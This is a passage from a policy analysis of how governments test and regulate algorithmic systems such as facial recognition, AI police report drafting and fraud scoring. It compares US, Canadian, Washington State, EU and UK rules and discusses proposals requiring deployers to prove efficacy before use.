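The Manchester trial tested a version of Draft One built on GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, but the journal version of the study appears in a 2026 volume. DWP published its Copilot evaluation in January 2026, ten months after the trial ended, and warned that newer versions might perform differently. The cross-government evaluation did not cover agents, which can work with an organisation's own data, because Microsoft added them partway through the trial. Hertfordshire tested version 1 of its tool. AI models have become far more capable since these trials, and many can now carry out long tasks instead of only drafting text.

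A vendor can therefore fairly say that an unfavourable result from 2024 does not describe its current product. By the same reasoning, the time savings of 82% in Fort Collins and 26 minutes in Whitehall don't describe it either. The tool may have improved, but that claim needs evidence.

Findings about error rates and draft quality go out of date quickly because they depend on the model. The data entry around a police narrative and the officer's duty to check the text depend less on the model, and could limit the savings even from a much better one. People will probably also continue to overestimate their savings.

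The National Policing Institute's *AI in Policing Beyond the Early Adopters* (2026) expects research to keep lagging behind the tools and advises police agencies to measure whether their own pilots save time. Its evidence summary mentions two randomized studies that did not find the savings early adopters report. These appear to be the Manchester trial and the survey of the same officers, so they are not two separate tests. The Berkeley Criminal Law & Justice Center's *Recommendations for the Use of AI Police Report Technology and CVSA* (2025) advised the city council to wait for further research before adopting such software. Waiting avoids an expensive mistake, but the research may describe an older version of the software by the time it arrives.

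An agency could instead keep a small trial running, switching the tool on for each officer in randomly chosen weeks and comparing that officer's reports with and without it, using timestamps the records system already keeps. The Manchester officers in the study wrote about 6,000 reports a year. If report times varied as much as they did in that study, an agency with the same number of reports could estimate the effect to within about 9 percentage points after three months and about 5 after a year. That would be precise enough to test a claimed 50% saving every quarter, but not to detect a 3% saving. According to the National Policing Institute, 93% of US police agencies have fewer than 100 officers, so most would have to pool their records with other forces to reach even that precision.

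## Rules that require testing before use

Agencies, researchers or reporters chose to run most of the tests described so far. A pre-deployment evidence requirement instead forbids a public body from using a system until specified evidence about it exists. Under the Bridges ruling, British police already have a general duty to look for bias, and US consumer law requires vendors to substantiate their advertising. The US federal government, Canada, Washington State and the European Union have written more detailed rules, and the UK plans to do so. These rules differ in what evidence they require, who produces and checks it, what happens if it is poor, and who is exempt.

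### Two memoranda for US federal agencies

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, tells federal agencies how they may use AI. Under the Biden administration, it issued memorandum M-24-10, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Under the Trump administration, it replaced that memorandum in April 2025 with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). The two have much in common, and *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2026) traces both to a decade of advocacy by civil society, industry and academics.

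Most of the requirements apply only to "high-impact" AI, which the newer memorandum defines as AI whose output is a "principal basis" for a decision that significantly affects someone's rights, safety or access to services. OMB presumes that a long list of uses is high-impact, including facial recognition, crime forecasting and weapon detection by law enforcement, and the detection of benefit fraud. Most of the systems in earlier sections would be on the list if a federal agency ran them, but cities, states and foreign governments ran them. Under M-24-10, agencies also did not have to attach its requirements to federal grants.

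| | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before use | In conditions as close as possible to real use. No use unless the results show the expected benefits and enough control of the risks | Testing and risk plans that reflect "expected real-world outcomes" |
| Differences between groups | Measure differences in performance between demographic groups in a real-world context | Describe any data on protected groups and the potential effects on civil rights |
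| Impact assessment | Benefits must meaningfully outweigh risks | Compare benefits with existing processes, list costs and savings, and have an official sign to accept the risk |
| Reviewer | An office in the agency that was not directly involved in development | A person in the agency who was not involved in development |
| Pilots | A final stage of testing, with safeguards | Exempt if small, short and certified by the agency's chief AI officer |
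| Waivers | The chief AI officer may waive a requirement in writing | The same |

Under both memoranda, the agency produces the evidence. If the vendor will not share its code or data, the agency has to test the system from outside, for example by sending it queries and observing the answers. It may also give the vendor test data and ask for the results. This second method is better than relying on the vendor's marketing material because the agency picks the cases, but the vendor still runs the test.

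The reviewer works for the agency, which also pays for the test, holds the data and decides what to publish. The review is a useful second opinion, but not an independent evaluation in the sense used so far. Under M-25-21, the reviewer's comments go to the official who decides whether to accept the risk and can accept it despite the reviewer's objections.

The main loss in 2025 was OMB's statement that agencies should not use a system whose tests fail to show the expected benefit. Agencies must still stop using high-impact AI if they cannot properly mitigate its risks. The newer memorandum is better on costs, because in it OMB asks agencies to compare them with expected savings. DWP could not have made that comparison for its advances model.

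The exemption for pilots is partly reasonable, since a field test requires some real use. But OMB does not define "limited scale and duration", and it asks for the minimum practices during a pilot only "where practicable". The Met's ten trials and Amsterdam's pilot with nearly 1,600 applicants could both have qualified. The exemption does not require agencies to measure anything during a pilot.

### What agencies did by April 2026

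M-25-21 gave agencies 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document that their high-impact systems complied or to stop using them. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports on how 28 agencies responded. The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued anything that fell short. The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the compliance fields for 90 deployed systems, including tools that help doctors review colonoscopies and breast exams, and retired four others or moved them back to development. These responses suggest the deadline had some effect.

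Other agencies reclassified their systems instead. The Environmental Protection Agency decided that a records management system was no longer high-impact, and the Department of Energy did the same for two Microsoft Copilot tools at a national laboratory. Both decisions may be right, since an office assistant is rarely the main basis for a decision about someone's rights. But reclassifying a system is much faster than field-testing it, which takes months.

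NASA said its one high-impact system had the proper guardrails, but its inventory listed the independent review as incomplete. The departments of Justice, Commerce, Transportation, Health and Human Services, and Homeland Security (DHS) had posted no update. The only waiver FedScoop describes excused a document search tool at Los Alamos from independent review, although the Department of Energy did not class the tool as high-impact.

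DHS had reported better progress under the earlier rules. In December 2024, it listed 29 deployed systems that affected safety or rights and said 24 already complied (DHS, 2024). Its 2026 update came months after the deadline, according to FedScoop, and showed more than 50 high-impact systems at various stages.

Mobile Fortify is an app that immigration agents use to photograph people and check their identity against a database. FedScoop reported that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) was using it in January 2026 without having finished the impact assessment. DHS AI Explorer's *US Department of Homeland Security*, an unofficial viewer of the inventory, lists the app as in use since May 2025. About seven weeks before that, OMB had withdrawn rules that would have required ICE to finish testing first unless it obtained a waiver. According to the same entry, ICE "did not train, test,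 or evaluate" the underlying models. ICE gets access to them through Customs and Border Protection, whose vendor is NEC. Customs and Border Protection may have tested the models, but its tests would not necessarily cover the conditions in which ICE agents use the app.

A second way for an agency to avoid the stricter category is to argue that a person makes the decision. Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, writes that DHS does this for some tools by pointing to human review. M-25-21 does not support this as a general rule, because OMB states that AI can be high-impact with or without human oversight. Agencies can still argue that an output is only one input among several. The government's personnel office used similar reasoning in August 2026, when it advised that AI which supports the evaluation of job applicants is probably outside the category,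 according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). But some staff treat a supporting output as the answer, as the British inspectors found with database searches, and an agency can't know how often this happens without testing.

Outside checks on these classifications are rare and come late. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) says that the Small Business Administration reported no high-impact systems at the deadline, and that its inspector general asked for better classification in September. In October, DHS adopted a policy that lets its chief AI officer waive any requirement in the department's AI directive, including its list of prohibited uses, according to FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy* (2026). OMB's conditions for waivers are narrower, requiring the official to show in writing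 that meeting a requirement would increase risk overall or unacceptably impede critical operations.

### Canada: a published review

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* applies to federal departments that use software to make or support administrative decisions, meaning decisions that can affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. Its scope is wider than the American one in two ways. It covers systems that only support a decision, so a department is not exempt because an official signs off. It also covers systems that follow fixed rules, which OMB's definition of AI leaves out. The directive would therefore cover an averaging rule like Robodebt's, which neither American memorandum would.

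A department begins by assessing its own system with a questionnaire about the system's design, algorithm, data, type of decision and likely impact. Each answer carries a weight, and the total places the project at one of four impact levels. According to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the level determines which safeguards the department must adopt, and adopting them does not lower the level.

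For projects at levels 2 to 4, the department must consult qualified experts and publish the full peer review, or a plain-language summary, before the system goes into production. For the highest level, the Government of Canada's draft *How should I implement an Automated Decision System?* asks for at least two of the following reviewers: experts from the national research council or statistics agency, university staff, researchers from non-governmental organisations and contracted specialists. Publishing the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal is an alternative.

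The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* leaves the department to find and select the reviewers, so the review is a commissioned evaluation. In many cases the reviewers will assess a description of the system and the department's own test results instead of running a test. The rule's strength is that the department has to publish the findings before launch. The Australian departments that left inconvenient legal advice in draft would have found it harder to do that with such a review. The rule's weakness is that a critical review does not in itself prevent the launch.

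### Washington State: access for outside testers

Washington State's 2020 law on government use of facial recognition requires an agency to test the software "in operational conditions" before using it for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects (Washington State Legislature, 2020, *Testing*). The law sets no error rate or sample size, and its only requirement on method is to follow the developer's guidance. Before buying or using the software, the agency must also publish an accountability report on the software's capabilities, limitations and purpose, and take public comments on the report, according to Akin Gump's *Washington Passes Landmark Facial Recognition Law*.

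Unusually, the law also sets requirements for vendors. Under the Washington State Legislature's *Performance differences across subpopulations*, an agency may use only vendors that offer a technical interface through which others can independently test for accuracy and unfair differences between groups. If a test finds unfair differences, the vendor has 90 days to develop and implement a plan to reduce them, according to the law firm Knobbe Martens.

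This would have solved one of the problems in the Bridges case, where NEC would not disclose how it had trained its software. A tester with access to the interface doesn't need the training data, because they can submit pairs of photographs with known answers and count the errors in each group. But the law only allows these tests and doesn't require anyone to run them, so if no university or campaign group has the money and the photographs, the vendor will never have to produce a plan. An interface test is also a technology evaluation, and would not show how the software performs with a particular police van in poor light.

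A separate bill, Washington State Legislature's *SHB 1654*, would have been much stricter. It would have restricted government use of facial recognition until the state's attorney general certified that outsiders had tested the five most common systems under operational conditions. The tests had to show "no statistically significant variation" in accuracy by characteristics such as race and skin tone. This standard has the same flaw as the British police's claims about the Met's software, because a smaller test is more likely to meet it. A better rule would state the largest acceptable difference between groups and require a test big enough to rule out anything larger.

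### The EU AI Act: mostly self-assessment

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, puts most duties on the provider, meaning whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it into service under their own name. The Act lists high-risk uses, including most remote facial recognition, systems that decide who is entitled to public benefits, and several kinds of police software that assess individuals. Before a high-risk system goes into use, its provider must test it against measures and thresholds chosen in advance. The provider must also examine the data for bias. The Act sets no minimum accuracy, but the provider must state the system's accuracy in the instructions, including its performance for particular groups where appropriate.

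For nearly all the listed uses, the provider then assesses its own compliance and signs a declaration. If Rotterdam or Amsterdam built its fraud model today, the city would probably count as the provider, so the same office would design, test and certify the model.

Biometric systems are the exception. Their providers may assess themselves only if they have fully applied official European technical standards; otherwise an outside body must examine the system. For software meant for the police, that body is the national market surveillance authority, which in this field is usually a data protection regulator. These regulators know the law well, but few have tested face-matching software, so they would probably have to hire a laboratory or rely on the vendor's results.

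A public body must also write a fundamental rights impact assessment before it first uses a high-risk system. The assessment describes how and how often the body will use the system, who may be affected, what could go wrong, how people will oversee the system, and what will happen if harm occurs. The body must send the results to the regulator, which does not have to approve them. The assessment must cover foreseeable harms but does not have to include measurements, so a public body could complete it honestly without knowing the system's error rate.

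Regulators can order a provider to fix or withdraw a system that does not comply, and can impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Each member state decides whether its public bodies can be fined. Software that forecasts where crime will happen is not on the high-risk list, so a product like PredPol's would not be subject to these duties, although OMB's list includes crime forecasting. Systems that only carry out a narrow or preparatory task can also fall outside the rules, unless they profile people.

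The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The technical standards were late, so providers would have had to prove compliance without them. High-risk systems that public authorities already use must comply by August 2030. A separate ban on live facial recognition by police in public places has applied since February 2025. It has exceptions for finding victims, preventing imminent threats and locating suspects in serious crimes, and these normally require prior approval from a judge or independent authority.

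### The UK's planned framework

The British government opened the Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025) on 4 December 2025, the day it published the laboratory's findings of bias in the Police National Database. Eleven months later, it concluded in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) that law enforcement technology must be "rigorously and independently tested" for bias by age, gender and race. A new law will require facial recognition to be intelligence-led and proportionate, and a statutory code of practice will set standards for all forces.

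An independent watchdog will monitor compliance. If a force breaks the rules, the watchdog can ask a court for an injunction to stop the force from using the technology. This would be a stronger sanction than any British regulator has used in the cases so far, but it applies after a breach. The announcement does not give the watchdog the power to approve a system before a force starts using it. According to the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026), the watchdog will take over the functions of existing oversight roles, and the framework will also cover other public bodies.

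The announcement sets no maximum error rate and doesn't say who will choose the threshold. In every British test described above, the threshold determined whether the bias was small or large. The announcement mentions tests for bias but not for missed faces or effects on crime. William Webster, the existing Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomed the plans, but in his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) he asked who will judge the "efficacy and acceptability" of each technology and how national standards will emerge. The answers may come with the Police Reform Bill.

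The government's use of existing tests is not encouraging. According to Computer Weekly, the government had told a parliamentary committee that independent tests of the algorithms meant forces were meeting their equality duty. Essex Police relied on such tests but did not know how often the system missed people on the county's streets. The Home Office now describes the new database algorithm as "proven to be highly accurate and without bias", but its own summary of the tests made that claim only for some settings.

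### Registers, and updates

Several of these governments also publish registers of the algorithms that public bodies use. US agencies must post an inventory every year, the Netherlands has its Algorithm Register, and the EU is setting up a database of high-risk systems, though the public won't see its police and migration entries. Registers help outsiders discover that a system exists. In the case of DWP's advances model, that took freedom of information requests. Registers are much less useful as evidence. Rotterdam's entry misdescribed the model's inputs, and Amsterdam's repeats claims that the pilot contradicted. Congress's auditors found that the inventory DHS published in January 2026 contained the required information, but according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026), the entries have little detail on how the immigration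 enforcement tools perform. Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026), in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law*, argue that the department has not met even the current administration's minimal standards. A register would be more useful to a regulator if each entry had to include the latest test, with its date, threshold, sample size and error rates.

A test also covers only the version of the system that was tested. M-24-10 was the strictest on this point, requiring a review with a new test in real conditions at least once a year and after any significant modification. Under M-25-21, an agency sets its own review schedule and procedure for significant modifications in the impact assessment. Canadian departments must complete a new impact assessment after a significant modification, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on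 Automated Decision-Making*. The EU requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, but not for changes that the provider planned and assessed in advance.

These duties depend on someone recognizing that an update is significant. OMB defines a significant modification as one that alters the system's impact enough to make earlier evaluations misleading. An agency often can't tell whether an update has had this effect until it repeats the evaluation, and the vendor, which knows what it changed, has a reason to call the update minor. Testing every year on a fixed schedule, or counting every new version of the matching algorithm as significant, avoids disputes over which updates qualify.

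### Essex under each set of rules

Essex Police learned how many people the system missed only after beginning deployments. The force resumed deployments after a software update without retesting the system with volunteers. The table shows what each set of rules would have required if it had applied in Essex, and the requirements differ widely.

| Rules | Before the first deployment | After the update |
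|---|---|---|
| US, 2024 | Test in realistic conditions, with results by demographic group, and a review by an uninvolved official | A new test in realistic conditions |
| US, 2025 | Testing of the force's own design and a signed impact assessment, with pilots exempt | Whatever the force's own procedure required |
| Canada | Published expert review, if a police alert counts as supporting an administrative decision | A new impact assessment |
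| Washington | Test in operational conditions, a public report, and a supplier that allows outside tests | No set retest |
| EU | Outside examination or European standards, a rights assessment, and prior authorisation to search for serious offenders | A new examination if the change is substantial |
| UK, planned | Independent test for bias | Not yet specified |

The EU rules would have changed the most, because they would have barred the force from scanning crowds for people wanted for lesser offences, however accurate the software was. Washington also restricts live identification, generally allowing it only with a warrant or in an emergency. Both sets of rules are less demanding about evidence of accuracy. The officers' walk-through in July 2024 might have satisfied Washington's operational test, and a European vendor could have declared a recognition rate from clear summer video.

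The British plan might not have exposed the problem either. The National Physical Laboratory's independent test for bias found the software equitable at the setting Essex uses. A force could cite that test and comply with the rules as announced, while its own cameras missed half the people it was looking for. The Canadian procedure would probably have helped sooner, because an expert reviewing the supplier's "bias differential" of 0.0006 in early 2024 could have pointed out what journalists did a year later.

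Only the withdrawn American memorandum would clearly have required something like the Cambridge study, before the first deployment and again after the update. Even so, the force would have designed the test, and its own official would have approved it. A small test can reveal a poor recognition rate. If 30 volunteers on the watchlist had each walked past the vans once, and the software had recognised about half of them, the margin of error would have been about 18 percentage points, small enough to show that the true rate was well below 89%. Reliably detecting a ten-point gap between Black and White volunteers at that recognition rate would take roughly 400 passes by each group, and none of the rules sets a minimum number.

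## Proposals to make the deployer prove its case first

Even the strictest existing rules let the deployer design the test and judge the result. In most of the earlier cases, journalists, campaigners or academics had to show that a system had failed, often years after it went into use. Several researchers want to reverse this burden of proof, so that a system without adequate evidence stays switched off. They disagree about which systems this should cover and who should do the testing.

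### Asking first whether the system works

Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, argue that policymakers and critics of AI assume, without saying so, that AI systems work, and so debate whether a system is fair or explainable without asking whether it does its job. Auditors of hiring software, for example, usually check that it selects people from each protected group at similar rates, but rarely check whether it can pick good employees.

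To show how often the assumption that AI systems work is wrong, Raji and colleagues selected 283 cases from a database of AI incidents compiled by journalists. In each case, which dated from 2012 to 2021, the technology itself had failed, and they sorted the failures by cause. Some systems were built for impossible tasks, such as detecting criminality from a face. Others had engineering faults, broke down in real conditions or never had the abilities their sellers advertised.

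The testing company ETS used voice recognition to find overseas students who had sent someone else to sit their English exams in the UK. It classed 58% of 58,459 tests as invalid. The Home Office began cancelling visas, although it lacked the expertise to check these results. Experts later put the method's error rate at 1% to 30%. If that means the share of "invalid" results that were wrong, between about 340 and 10,000 genuine tests were classed as invalid.

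Raji and colleagues mainly recommend that developers should have to assess a system's performance and disclose the results before anyone deploys it at scale. They add that buyers can enforce this themselves by setting performance requirements when they purchase. The paper has limits, though none weakens this recommendation. Its 283 cases can't show how common failure is, because they come from a database of things that went wrong. It calls predictive policing arguably impossible in practice, for lack of accurate crime data, yet the software in Plainfield beat chance at predicting robbery and assault. AI has also become far more capable since 2022.

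### Systems that predict what a person will do

*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) goes further, but only for machine learning systems that predict a person's future and are used to make decisions about that person. A score for a defendant's risk of reoffending, which a judge uses to set bail, is a typical example. The researchers reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 such systems and examined eight closely.

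They identify seven flaws that better engineering can't easily fix:

- A correct prediction can lead to a bad decision. Setting a high bail for a risky defendant may itself make reoffending more likely.
- Developers predict what they have data on. One tool meant to find patients with the greatest medical needs predicted their healthcare costs, which are a poor guide to need when some people struggle to get care.
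- The people in the training data differ from the people the tool is used on. In some US jurisdictions that used one pre-trial risk tool, violent reoffending was less than a tenth as common as in its data, and courts detained too many people.
- Life outcomes are hard to predict by any method.
- Performance differs between groups, and statistical corrections don't undo the inequality behind the difference.
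- Giving people a real chance to contest decisions uses up the savings that justified the software.
- People change their behaviour to suit the score.

An AI tool can perform much worse outside its developer's own tests, as a sepsis warning tool from the health technology company Epic did. Epic claimed a probability of 0.76 to 0.83 that the tool would rank a random patient who develops sepsis above a random patient who does not. Guessing would give a probability of 0.5. An independent study in 2021 measured 0.63, after hundreds of hospitals had already used the tool.

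Wang and colleagues conclude that systems of this type are illegitimate by default unless the developer can justify how its system avoids the flaws. A post on their website, AI as Normal Technology, offers a rubric of 27 questions for challenging a developer's claims. The version published in 2024 claims that such systems fail "on [their] own terms", meaning that they don't deliver what their sellers promise. This factual claim is harder to establish than a default rule, which only requires the developer to make its case first. The researchers say that the evidence of a flaw is partial or circumstantial for some of the eight systems.

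Their proposal would not cover most of the systems in earlier sections. Face matching and gunshot detection estimate whether something is already true, and arguably benefit fraud models do too. Several of the flaws also apply to officials, who rely on poor records and make decisions about applicants who learn to please them.

### Why good predictions were not enough in Wisconsin

Wisconsin's dropout warnings are a good test of the claim that accurate predictions may not help, because the predictions were fairly accurate. Perdomo and colleagues measured a score of 0.80 across about 215,000 pupils, on the same scale used for the sepsis tool. The system's designer had estimated 0.86.

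To estimate the effect on graduation, the researchers compared pupils just on either side of the cut-offs between risk groups. The software estimated each pupil's probability of graduating on time and added a margin of about 0.03. It rated pupils high-risk if the total was below 0.785, and moderate or low-risk otherwise.

The estimated gain of about 5% from a high-risk label was 4.8 percentage points before rounding (plausible range −2.0 to 11.6), based on the 1,888 pupils within 0.01 of the high-risk cut-off. The estimate for the cut-off between low and moderate risk was 2.2 points, and its range also included zero. The researchers note that 4.8 points is about the gap between a school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. It would be surprising for a label alone to have so large an effect, which is a reason to suspect that the true figure is lower.

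Two randomised trials of similar systems elsewhere were also discouraging. In one, with 73 schools and about 38,000 pupils, the schools that received a warning system had slightly less chronic absence after a year but no fewer suspensions or low grades. The other, with 41 schools over two years, had similar results. Neither trial lasted long enough to determine the effect on graduation.

Perdomo and colleagues argue that the state could have done without individual scores because of the large differences between schools. Within a single school, a pupil's test scores, race and gender did little to predict who would graduate. Five schools accounted for 10% of the state's dropouts. If extra help works for any pupil who isn't already very likely to graduate, giving it to whole schools would do as much good as picking pupils by score. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that this would be a "much more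 actionable" way to raise graduation rates. The finding comes from a calculation, not a trial, and the researchers warn against applying it to places unlike Wisconsin, such as New York City. Still, a rule that required only accuracy would have approved the system. A more useful rule would also require evidence that the system improved on the cheapest alternative.

### Approval on the model of medicines

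*An FDA for Algorithms* (Tutt, 2017) proposed a US agency modelled on the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell a drug. Developers of certain complex and dangerous algorithms would have to show that they were safe and effective for their intended use before selling them. The agency could also approve a product for limited uses, such as a self-driving system for motorways only, and punish anyone who marketed it for others. A single agency could apply what it learned from one product to the next, whereas separate transport, health and finance regulators might each have to build that knowledge themselves.

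Tutt would sort algorithms partly by complexity, from simple fixed rules to systems whose behaviour nobody can explain, and exempt most of the simple ones from scrutiny. Severity of harm is a better criterion, because Robodebt was a fixed rule that anyone could have applied with a calculator and would probably have been exempt.

His sample performance standards are more useful. A self-driving car would have to be involved in fewer than 1.13 fatal accidents per 100 million miles, the human rate in 2012, "with 95% statistical confidence". A developer whose cars had no fatal accidents would need about 265 million miles to show this. A test with no errors in *n* attempts can rule out, at that level of confidence, only error rates above about 3/*n*. To prove that a street camera wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 10,000 passers-by, a police force would need 30,000 passes without a false alert. A standard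 in this form removes the advantage that small tests have under a rule of "no significant difference", because a small test can't meet it.

The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, warns that an approval agency could encourage "check-box certification" and come under the influence of the companies it regulates. R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an “FDA for Algorithms”* opposes the idea outright. *Regulating Black-Box Medicine* suggests a middle course for medical software. Developers would disclose information about their algorithms so that hospitals and insurers could evaluate them alongside the regulator and report how they performed in practice.

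Medicines are also an imperfect model for systems whose performance depends on their surroundings. A pill is the same in every town, but the software in Essex recognised far fewer people when used from police vans than in the laboratory's test. Even if an agency approved the software, somebody would still have to test each way of using it.

### Responses to the UK consultation

The fullest recent proposal is *Government consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use* (Oswald, McCartney and colleagues, 2026), by a publicly funded team researching AI in criminal justice. The proposal would make it an offence to carry out the regulated activities without meeting the law's conditions. A regulator would sort these activities into three levels of risk, using criteria such as intrusiveness and seriousness of harm. For low-risk uses, such as a camera that switches on when someone is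 present, a police force would follow a code of practice and update a public register. For medium-risk uses, including searches of stored images for a face, it would also have to notify the regulator and register its test results. High-risk uses, such as live facial recognition, would need certified technology and the regulator's prior authorisation.

Under this scheme, the bias in the Police National Database would have appeared on a register instead of being known only to officials for more than a year. The regulator would also review changes to thresholds. The proposal wouldn't accept arrest counts as proof of success, because officers at a camera van may arrest whoever walks past while nobody looks for more dangerous suspects. It also criticises the National Physical Laboratory's tests for leaving out real police images of varying quality, bad weather, and the way officers act on the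 results.

Other respondents wanted stricter scrutiny for more intrusive uses. Liberty, in *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), asked that the most intrusive uses require the strongest justification. Gikay (2026), of Brunel University, would require independent authorisation for certain deployments, on top of the internal approval that police now use. The law reform charity JUSTICE (2026) wanted the rules to cover local authorities and the tax and benefits departments when they enforce the law, which would include systems like DWP's.

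When the Home Office announced its planned watchdog, it cited the before-and-after fall in crime in Croydon to support its case for facial recognition. The Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner has asked whether the watchdog will have enough money and specialist expertise.

### Rolling out in stages, by lot

An agency can gather much of the evidence while it introduces a system, if it plans the order of the stages. A cautious agency first tests the system on recorded data, then does a trial run on live cases without acting on the outputs, then uses the system in a few places, and expands only if each stage meets a target set in advance. The trial run measures accuracy, but only the later stages can measure the system's effect, because until then nobody has acted on its outputs.

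Agencies can rarely equip everyone at once, so they could choose the order at random, as the British government's evaluation guidance suggests. In an invented example, the government buys a camera van for each of 24 police forces and can deliver six per quarter. It draws lots for the order and records arrests of wanted people per officer hour in all 24 forces from the start. During the first three quarters, the forces still waiting are the comparison group. By the end of the year every force has a van, and influence has played no part in the order. The Home Office is spending £11 million to triple the number of live facial recognition vans, an expansion that would suit this method.

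Rolling out a system in random order works best for outcomes that appear within months, such as response times. Once everyone has the system, the comparison group is gone, so a roll-out over one school year could not have measured Wisconsin's graduation rates four years later. With only 24 forces, a random-order roll-out would also miss small effects.

### Who tests, and who pays

In interviews by Oswald and colleagues, people working in criminal justice said that a rigorous evaluation could take up to 30% of a project's budget. The researchers think this tempts police forces to accept cheap assurances from suppliers. The 43 forces in England and Wales often work on identical problems separately and buy incompatible tools. The researchers suggest that a national body could share the cost of testing, and that the regulator could license university laboratories to do some of it. Most of them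 are academics, so they have some stake in the last suggestion.

Suppose 40 forces each spend £400,000 on the same software and use 30% of that for their own evaluation. The evaluations would cost £4.8 million in total. One shared laboratory test for £400,000, plus a small street test in each force for £30,000, would cost £1.6 million. These figures are invented, but sharing saves money because the laboratory work only needs doing once per version. The street tests can't be shared, for the reason Essex discovered.

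Pooling money doesn't make the testers independent if the police still choose them. A neutral fund could solve this by collecting a levy from every deployer or vendor, selecting the tester, signing the contract and publishing the result. A laboratory could then report poor results without losing its next job. The fund's board would need protection from the industry and the police. An alternative is wider disclosure. Tutt describes disclosure as a scale that varies in depth, audience and timing, so a department need not choose between full secrecy and full publication.

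### Objections and replies

Delay can do harm. Wisconsin has about 65,000 pupils in each grade, and the system labelled about 11% of them, roughly 7,000 a year, high-risk. If the label raised their graduation rate by 4.8 points, the upper end of the plausible range, postponing it for a year would have meant about 340 fewer pupils graduating on time. At the lower end, the label would have prevented about 140 from graduating on time. The estimate strictly applies only to pupils near the cut-off, but it shows that a regulator takes a risk whether or not it waits. A staged roll-out reduces the harm from waiting, and Oswald and colleagues would allow emergency use where the threatened harm is serious.

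A second objection is that trials experiment on people who never agreed to take part. It is a serious one for trials like the Met's, in which passers-by faced arrest. But an agency that introduces an untested system for everyone is also experimenting, without recording the results. Agencies can avoid most of the problem by testing on volunteers or by running the system live without consequences for the public. If a trial has to affect the public, choosing at random between two lawful and reasonable practices is easier to justify than subjecting some people to extra investigation just to measure something.

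Some effects may be too small to detect, but Wisconsin could probably have detected a 4.8-point effect with a different study design. The researchers' method had to estimate how graduation changes with the score on each side of the cut-off, so they would have needed about four times as many pupils near it for an 80% chance of detecting an effect that size. If the state had randomly chosen which of those pupils got the high-risk label, about 1,800 would have been enough, fewer than the study had. This assumes that one pupil's label doesn't affect another's. Where an effect is undetectable, the deployer can still try to show that the tool is cheap and does no serious harm, but it shouldn't advertise a benefit.

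Updates can make a test obsolete before anyone publishes it. Evaluators can keep recorded test data and run each new version on it, which takes far less time than recruiting volunteers again. Field tests are slower, so updates that change the matching or scoring should get them first. If an approval covers only the tested version, the vendor has a reason to cooperate with the next test.

Finally, nobody asked caseworkers or police officers to prove their accuracy first. This is a good argument for measuring their accuracy, as Amsterdam did, and Tutt's standard for cars already uses human drivers as the benchmark. It is a weaker argument for exempting software, because one bad rule can affect hundreds of thousands of people before anyone notices, as Robodebt's did, whereas one bad caseworker affects far fewer. But software repeats its mistakes consistently, which makes them easier to find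 and correct. If a tool makes fewer mistakes than staff, requiring near-perfection would keep the worse method in place.

### A graded standard

Most of these objections apply to a single standard for every system. Oswald and colleagues already tie the burden to intrusiveness and seriousness of harm. Ease of reversal deserves a place beside them, because an agency can switch off a drafting assistant tomorrow but can't give back two days spent in custody. Put together, the proposals suggest something like this:

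| If the system is wrong | Examples | Evidence before use | Drawn from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor harm, quickly undone | Drafting assistants | A test of the basic task, an entry in a public register | Raji and colleagues, Oswald and colleagues |
| Serious harm, or slow to undo | Choosing benefit claims to review, searching custody photographs | Registered error rates by group, a comparison with current practice and with a simpler alternative | Oswald and colleagues, Perdomo and colleagues |
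| Severe harm, or hard to undo | Live facial recognition, automatic debts | Tests by the regulator or a licensed laboratory, a field test, approval limited to the tested version and use | Tutt, Oswald and colleagues |

The deployer of a system that predicts an individual's future would also have to address the seven flaws, whichever row the system falls in. The regulator should decide which row applies, as Oswald and colleagues propose, because a deployer that classifies its own system can choose the lightest requirements. The number of people affected matters too. A one-day delay to a benefit advance is a small harm to one honest applicant, but a larger one when a department imposes it on thousands.

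Wisconsin's warnings would probably belong in the middle row, because help missed at 14 can be hard to make up later. The state could have kept the warnings running while it drew lots among students near the cut-off and tried the school-level alternative in a few districts.
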